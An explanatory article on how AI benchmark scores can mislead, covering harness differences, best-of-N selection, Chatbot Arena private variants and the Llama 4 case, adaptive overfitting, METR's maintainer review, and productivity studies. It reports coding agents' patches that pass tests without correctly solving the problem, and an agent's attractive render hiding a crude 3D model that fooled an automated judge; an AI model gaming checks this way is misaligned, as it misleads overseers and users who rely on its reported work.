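A model's score can rise without any change to the model and without any cheating. The evaluator may have given it a better harness, more attempts or more time to think, or the developer may have tested fifty versions and published the best result. The web shop benefits from only some of these changes.

### The same model in different harnesses

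Epoch AI found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. For comparison, the best published score on that benchmark rose by six points in the half-year before OpenAI audited it.

Settings matter less on simple question-and-answer tests. One such test, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions. Common testing programs run it with different instructions and amounts of randomness in the model's answers. When Epoch AI varied both, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has too few questions for these differences to be statistically significant. Repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much.

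The company that hosts the model can matter more. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's results for the open model GLM-4.6, which scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests when busy, and Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. The low scores partly reflect bad service, which those hosts' customers would also get, and are not evidence that the model is weak.

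The largest harness effect is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score measures a player's efficiency against a human baseline, not the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at first. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

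ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks it does not publish. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
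|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Raising the effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter.

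Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had published the same comparison without mentioning the harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, not 92.

### Which harness answers a customer's question

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize now reports results from both and labels them.

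A company that buys a finished coding agent needs that agent's score as sold, at the effort level it will use and the price it will pay. If its engineers only want to choose a model for a harness they will build themselves, scores from a common harness are a better guide. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research group, runs every model in the same command-line harness with no special tools. A common harness isn't neutral, because it may suit one model's training better than another's. The safest comparison uses the harness the company will actually run.

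OpenAI's tuned harness is a real improvement to the product if customers can use it and it helps with their own work. They can use it, because ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding product Codex and the OpenAI API all offer the two settings. It probably helps with long jobs, since remembering earlier reasoning is useful well beyond puzzle games. But the ARC-AGI-3 results only cover games, so the shop would have to run the agent on its own bugs with the settings on and off to measure how much they help.

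### More attempts, partial credit and missing tasks

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of repairing a certain bug each time it tries. If the evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them passes, the chance of success is

$$1-(1-0.3)^5 = 83\%.$$

The shop gets this benefit only if it can tell which of the five patches is right. It doesn't have the evaluator's hidden tests, so it has to choose using its own tests and its engineers' time, and it pays for all five attempts.

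Extra attempts eventually stop helping. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, 32 times with GPT-5, the model's combined score levelled off below 50%. Counting every problem that any model had solved on any run raised the score to 57%, but customers could not buy a system that combined all those models and runs.

Partial credit can have an even larger effect. If each bug has four tests and an agent's patches always pass three of them, the agent scores 75% when the evaluator averages over tests and 0% when a patch must pass all four. The stricter rule is closer to what the shop wants, because its engineers won't accept a patch that fixes discount codes but breaks gift vouchers. Scoring rules also change over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in October 2026 Arena replaced the simple rules that detected agents' failed commands with a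 judge model and changed how it turned those failures into a score. An agent's position could therefore move without any change to the agent itself.

Evaluators also leave out tasks that won't run. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of problems with its testing infrastructure. If a model would pass 350 of the 500 tasks, its score on the full set would be 70%. Dropping 23 tasks it would have failed raises the score to 73.4%, and dropping 23 it would have passed lowers it to 68.6%. Readers need the list of missing tasks to work out which case is closer to what happened.

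### The best of ten equal variants

Developers usually finish with several candidate versions of a model and test them all. If a version's true pass rate is 70%, its measured score on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.05 percentage points.

Suppose ten variants all have a true pass rate of 70%, and their errors are independent. Some will score above 70% by luck, and the highest score will on average be about 1.54 standard errors, or 3.2 points, too high. A developer who publishes only that score will therefore report about 73% on average for a model whose true rate is 70%, even if every run was done properly.

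The errors aren't independent in practice, because all ten variants attempt the same 500 bugs. If the benchmark builder happened to choose bugs that suit this kind of agent, all ten scores are too high by a similar amount, and picking the best adds nothing to that shared error. Only the part that differs between variants matters for selection. If the errors of any two variants have correlation $\rho$, the average excess of the best score shrinks to

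$$c_N \times \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $c_N$ is the average highest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | Excess with independent errors | Excess with $\rho = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |

The 0.75 is invented, but high correlation is realistic. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that models trained for the same benchmark often make very similar predictions.

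Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly. Hyperparameters are settings a developer chooses before training, such as how quickly the model adjusts to its data. Developers normally choose them using a separate *validation set* and keep the test set for the final score. The researchers trained 36,000 small models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 configurations, picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compared the test scores of the two.

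Picking a configuration by its test score inflated the result. But in nearly half the runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, it made no difference, almost always because both methods chose the same configuration. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in the main results, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed as long as the researchers tuned every model the same way. A developer who tunes on the test set gains an unfair advantage over one who doesn't, so Fregonara and colleagues want developers to report the practice openly. Their largest model had 142 million parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment with coding agents.

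Real variants also differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. Running the winner again on fresh tasks separates ability from luck, since only a real advantage remains.

### Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 models

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena (now Arena), turns the votes into ratings using the Bradley-Terry model. If two models have strengths $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$, the first wins a vote with probability

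$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}.$$

On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes and an 11-point lead about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies tested many private variants of their models on Chatbot Arena and could withhold the scores they didn't like. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 pairings of unnamed models and asked the models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

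*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to estimate how much testing more variants raises the best score, but its results are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determines the result. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it shrank towards zero as new votes arrived.

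The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, simulates identical variants, so its 11 points come entirely from luck. The researchers' variants differ in strength, so their figure also includes the benefit of finding a better model. LMArena considers finding a better model a legitimate use of a benchmark, and it's right if the company then releases the model it picked and the voters' tastes match the customer's.

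Singh and colleagues also ran a live test in which they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only its higher score benefits from that noise. Both ratings had margins of roughly ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. At that precision, the best of ten identical entries would be rated about 15 points too high on average, until new votes corrected it.

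Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The lead researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena also denied that large companies got special access, saying that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed.

The Llama 4 case also had the problem that the tested model was not the one people could download. In April 2025 Meta announced a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, in a launch post that Willison reproduced. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* says this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users then noticed that the released model lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the pairings, and The Decoder (2025) found longer and more heavily formatted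 answers in them.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had labelled the model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. The published score was for this customised version, not the Maverick that people could download. When LMArena tested the unmodified model, it ranked below rivals that were months old, according to Neowin.

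Arena has since closed some of these gaps. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a company that launches a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model if the released version differs. A score based on votes from before the release stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies can still test several private variants and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Fresh votes remove the luck from a published score, but without those changes readers can't see how many variants a company tried.

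### Learning a test from its scores

Repeated testing can inflate a score by more than the best-of-ten calculation suggests, because developers learn from each result before making the next version. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and an entrant submits 100 sheets of random guesses and receives only a total score for each. The entrant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that nearly all the sheets have slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Taking the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets then gives a new sheet that scores about 64% on this test. On new questions, the entrant would still be guessing and would score about 50%.

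In theory, when submissions are adjusted using feedback from earlier scores on the same test, score inflation grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, according to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). When someone picks the best of $k$ variants made without feedback, inflation grows much more slowly with $k$, roughly as $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. It works as follows:

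1. The operator sets a margin, say one point, and remembers each entrant's best published score.
2. If a new submission beats that score by more than the margin, the operator publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest point.
3. Otherwise the operator repeats the old score.

If an entrant's displayed score is 70% and their next version scores 70.6%, the leaderboard still shows 70%. If that version scores 71.4%, the leaderboard shows 71%. The entrant can't exploit small lucky differences because the leaderboard never shows them. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best published score after $k$ submissions on a test set of $n$ examples is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so even a huge number of submissions adds little error. When they attacked the leaderboard, its scores stayed close to the true values, while those of a conventional leaderboard soon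 became inaccurate.

The protection weakens if one entrant opens many accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The method also requires the operator to keep the answers secret. Anyone can download SWE-bench Verified and run its tests, so a developer can score any number of versions privately and see which tasks each one failed.

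Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows entrants their scores on one part of the hidden test data during a competition and decides the final ranking on another part. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), comparing the two sets of scores often revealed significant overfitting. But when Roelofs and colleagues checked about a hundred competitions in 2019, they found little evidence of substantial overfitting, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports. New test sets for well-known image benchmarks, including ImageNet, gave a similar result.

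Most entrants are probably trying to build a better model, not to decode the answers, and their models resemble one another. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) also showed that tests are harder to exploit when each question has many possible answers. A bug has a huge number of possible patches, so random guessing would almost certainly fail. But Kaggle also hides the answers and limits how often entrants can submit. Its record is good evidence that score feedback alone does modest damage, but we can learn little from it about benchmarks whose tasks and solutions are public.

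Moritz Hardt, who devised the Ladder with Avrim Blum, has since written a book on benchmarks. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summarised his view as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and has studied where they went wrong and why they still drove progress. The Kaggle results fit his view that flawed benchmarks can drive progress, since rankings can remain useful even when developers break the textbook rule against reusing a test.

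### Private, refreshed and retired tests

Keeping the tasks private stops developers from training on them or running them themselves, but it also stops outsiders from checking them. Engineers were able to find broken tests in SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. Readers of a private benchmark also have to trust whoever holds it, so ties between benchmark builders and model developers matter more. The Decoder reports that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs. A private task also becomes less private once an evaluator sends it to a model on someone else's computers. Epoch AI notes that evaluators may avoid a developer's own service for this reason, even though it is often the most reliable way to run the model.

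Refreshing the tasks limits both memorisation and learning from feedback. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set after each round, so that developers can tune on it and outsiders can inspect it. But this year's tasks may be harder than last year's, so the evaluator has to run some of the same systems on both sets, with the same harness, to compare scores across years. This costs money and can't be done with a model that its company has withdrawn. Changing the harness also makes old and new scores less comparable, and Epoch AI warns readers that it significantly upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026.

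A benchmark also needs a retirement rule. It has stopped separating the best systems when their scores differ by less than the error margin or when most of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks. Epoch AI considers GPQA clearly saturated, for example. Builders should write the rule in advance. Otherwise, a developer could declare a benchmark obsolete as soon as a rival overtakes it. Retirement also ends the record of progress, and the replacement may be worse. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro to measure advanced coding ability more clearly, but more than half of that benchmark's tasks later needed repairs. Running the old and new benchmarks together for a while lets evaluators find such faults before they drop the old one.

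### What a report has to disclose

An outsider can check a score only by repeating the test, so the report has to include everything that could change the result:

- *The model*: its exact version, whether customers can get that version, the reasoning effort, the randomness setting, and the company and interface through which the evaluator reached it.
- *The harness*: its name and version, the full instructions, the tools, the internet access, and how it handles long histories.
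- *The limits*: attempts per task, how the evaluator chose among them, and the caps on time, text and money, with the amount actually spent.
- *The tasks*: the benchmark version, the number of tasks run, a list of those left out with reasons, and whether crashes and refused requests counted as failures.
- *The grading*: the grader's version, any judge model and its instructions, the rule for partial credit, and the treatment of exploits.
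- *The selection*: how many variants, harnesses and runs the developer tried on this benchmark, all their scores, and whether anyone chose the published one after seeing them.
- *The uncertainty*: the number of repeated runs, how much they varied, and the margin of error.

Readers can answer many of these questions themselves if the code is published. Epoch AI releases the task definitions for several benchmarks it runs, and ARC Prize publishes its testing program. But the code won't show how many variants a developer discarded, so readers depend on the developer to disclose that number or on a leaderboard operator who records every submission.

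## Comparing benchmark passes with the work people accept and use

Even if the grader is sound, the tasks are new to the model, the transcripts are clean and the settings are disclosed, the web shop's engineers may still reject half the patches that pass. To find out, someone has to show the passing work to the people who would use it and ask whether they would accept it. This directly tests criterion validity, and METR ran such a test on coding agents in March 2026.

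### Judging the work blind

The tester takes patches that passed the benchmark, mixes them with patches written by people, and hides who or what wrote each one. The people who normally approve patches then say whether they would accept each one. Reviewers are inconsistent, so a rejection rate means little until the tester knows how often the same reviewers reject good work.

METR recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. All three projects supply tasks to SWE-bench Verified, and the study covered 95 of its 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models from runs by Epoch AI. Judging by METR's counts for each model, 265 patches had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

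The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects from before the bug was fixed. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being acceptable. They knew that some patches came from people but not which ones. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise an old patch from the project's history or guess from the style that a model wrote it.

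The projects had already merged all 47 human patches (a *merge* adds a change to the main code), but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

### Working the adjustment

METR treated 68% as the acceptance rate that good work could expect from these reviewers, and divided by it:

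$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{raw acceptance}}{\text{acceptance of human patches}}.$$

If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks and accept 68% of the human patches, the model's adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. Tasks on which the model failed the tests count as rejections. The automated score needs no such adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

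Across the five models, adjusted acceptance averaged 24.2 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted its work on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. By that arithmetic, maintainers would reject a little over 40% of the passing work, even after allowing for their inconsistency. METR describes this share as "roughly half".

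The human baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its standard error is about 6.8 points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the 50% in the example anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Dividing by the baseline is also a special case of the correction for grading errors, with maintainers as the graders, a false-fail rate of 32%, and a false-pass rate of zero. If maintainers accepted 10% of inadequate patches, the estimate in the example would fall from 50% to $(0.34-0.10)/(0.68-0.10)$, or 41%.

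METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. The 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks, give some support for this, because the tests rejected a valid patch on only one task. That rate looks low compared with the audits that found overly strict tests across the benchmark. But METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

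### Why the maintainers turned patches down

Some patches passed the tests without correctly solving the reported problem, and others solved it but broke something else. The least serious reason for rejection was code quality, such as a patch being too wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Better tests could catch the first two problems, but SWE-bench Verified wasn't designed to assess style.

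The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was barely higher because the additional passing patches still fell short on quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

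METR also converted both measures into 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Test-passing patches | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
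| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length. METR trusts only the broad finding that the tests overstate the horizons by a lot. Still, GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests and ties for last when scored by the maintainers, which fits their comments on its code. A buyer who looked only at test passes would have thought GPT-5 and Opus 4 were equally good.

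It is much less clear whether the benchmark also exaggerates *progress*. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, it changed sign. By contrast, adjusted acceptance was lower than the automated score in all three projects.

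Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would read the review and try again. Better prompting might also fix many of the complaints about style, so METR does not claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work. The maintainers lacked the automated checks that normally run on every change, which made their reviews less realistic. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old, so the study would have to be repeated to find out whether the 24-point figure holds for current agents.

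### Writing the maintainer's standard into the grader

Few benchmark builders can hire maintainers to review every new model's work. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to write down maintainers' judgment in advance. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects built 150 tasks and a rubric for each, which took over 40 hours per task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Some rubric items are *blockers*, faults for which the maintainer would refuse the change. A patch with any blocker scores zero, and a patch with none earns a weighted score for the rubric items it meets.

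The grader runs ordinary tests for behaviour. It also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, and checks that the patch changes only the files it needs to. A model adapts the tests to the agent's code before they run, so that good solutions aren't rejected over a function's name. Another model judges readability. Before a task is added to the benchmark, its author tries to write a lazy or wrong solution that the rubric accepts, then writes a valid solution unlike the original and checks that it passes.

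One task asks for a single helper function that prints every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, so no behavioural test would catch this. The maintainer counted it as a blocker because the first line could end up in a different place from the rest if somebody later changed where the helper sends its output, but it might not matter to the web shop.

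At launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues claim far fewer grading errors than on other benchmarks, but they describe their headline figure of 81% in one place as a reduction in false passes and in another as a reduction in both false passes and false failures. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check the figure. A rubric is also only a prediction of what a maintainer would decide. To test that prediction, Cognition would have to ask maintainers who didn't help write the rubrics to judge passing and failing patches without knowing which had passed.

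### Time saved, and what developers believed

An accepted patch is of little use to a software team if its engineers spend longer revising it than they would have spent writing it. In early 2025 the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and most people expected them to save developers a lot of time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation for METR with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

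Sixteen developers listed real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

counting the time spent on changes after review. Developers had to define the tasks before the coin flip, so nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into three.

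$S$ was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers took longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after finishing the work they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. A customer's own impression of how much time an agent saves is therefore weak evidence, at least when nobody has timed the work.

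The trial isolates the effect of having AI because it randomly assigned which tasks got it. Its results describe 16 experts working on code they knew well, with tools that developers have since replaced. The trial also never varied the model, so it could not show whether the models' benchmark scores were wrong.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (the interval runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). It considers both figures unreliable because some developers wouldn't take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in 2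 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can underestimate the speedup from AI if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand, and AI shortens seven of them by 5% and the other three by 60%, a saving of 21.5% overall. If the developer withholds those three, the trial measures a saving of 5%. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup for this reason, but it can't tell by how much. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers. People who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long any one task had taken.

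### More changes, with fewer people reading them

Company records avoid the problem of volunteers who won't work without their AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Its unit of measurement is the *pull request*, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

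The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, but some of that rise would have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose use did not change in the same months, which gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46. This estimate depends on the method. Two stricter methods gave average increases at adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so busier or keener people may account for part of the difference.

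He and colleagues looked for signs of gaming because the company had turned its measure into a target. They found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting up work would have made it smaller. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat (a *revert* undoes an earlier change). That rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but a steady merge rate is less reassuring when people review a smaller share of pull requests.

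For the same reason, counting merges on a public site is no substitute for blind review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI were closed without any explicit review. An auditor who counts merges should also count how many changes somebody read, and check on the code months later. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) tracked how agents' code changes over time, and is cited by He and colleagues as evidence that developers rewrite or discard more of it than of other code.

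He and colleagues also tested whether better models increased output. Their data spans the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both large advances according to reviewers and benchmarks. Output rose after those releases, but the researchers found an equally large effect when they tested a fake release date in August 2025, a month they treated as having no model launch. The study is good evidence that using AI raised output, but it doesn't show which model was responsible.

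### From code to releases and users

Pull requests are still several steps from anything a customer can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before so many people had such tools, and compared what the two did next. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, the combined effects were:

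| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four.

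They explain the shrinking effect by bottlenecks. At each stage, the output of the stage before combines with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. A standard way to write this is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where $X$ is the code coming in, $H$ is human effort such as reviewing, and $\sigma$ is how easily one substitutes for the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho = -3$. Start with $X = H = 1$. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, as long as human effort stays the same. (The equal weights of one half are invented, and the real process has several such stages in a row.)

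This doesn't prove that review is the bottleneck in every project. Developers who adopted the tool may have differed from their matches in ways the researchers could not see, such as having just started an ambitious project. Low use of new apps could mean that the apps are poor or that people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. Marketplace data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, such as a repair to the shop's discount codes, however much money it saves.

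All these studies compare work with and without AI, or before and after adoption. None gives some customers a high-scoring model and others a low-scoring one, which would require an online experiment. The studies can show that high benchmark scores coexist with small gains in practice, but not how much ten more benchmark points would improve results.

### Paid work outside coding

Freelance projects have a built-in measure of success, since a client has to accept the work before paying for it. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real commissions in 23 fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to Scale AI, which built it with the Center for AI Safety, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. People compare the AI agent's files with those the professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's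 work at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder and Import AI (2026) give the top score as 16.1%. The models had improved, but the newer agents also had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft before submission. A client who uses the model without this setup should expect worse results.

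Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and 15.8% of its deliverables were acceptable. If every attempt used the whole budget, each acceptable deliverable would cost about $950 in computing, before counting the time people spend finding the good ones. The real cost is lower because many projects finish under the cap, but a 15.8% acceptance rate does not mean that a client would save 15.8% on freelance work.

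Human judging is expensive, so the Center built an automated judge and set its threshold to match the human verdicts on four earlier systems. Then it tried the judge on newer models:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its scores were two to three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the file in the right software to see this, and current agents are poor at using such software.

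GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, has a similar weakness. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect rising scores to go with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that an agent could take over a whole profession. In freelance work, for example, the client has already decided what to ask for, which is often a large part of an employee's job.

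Benchmark scores can be unrelated to how well a model does real work when the test and the work share only a subject. Medicine is the usual example, because exam questions present facts already selected for relevance and patient records don't. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) cites Alaa and colleagues (2025) as showing that high benchmark scores do not predict real-world performance.

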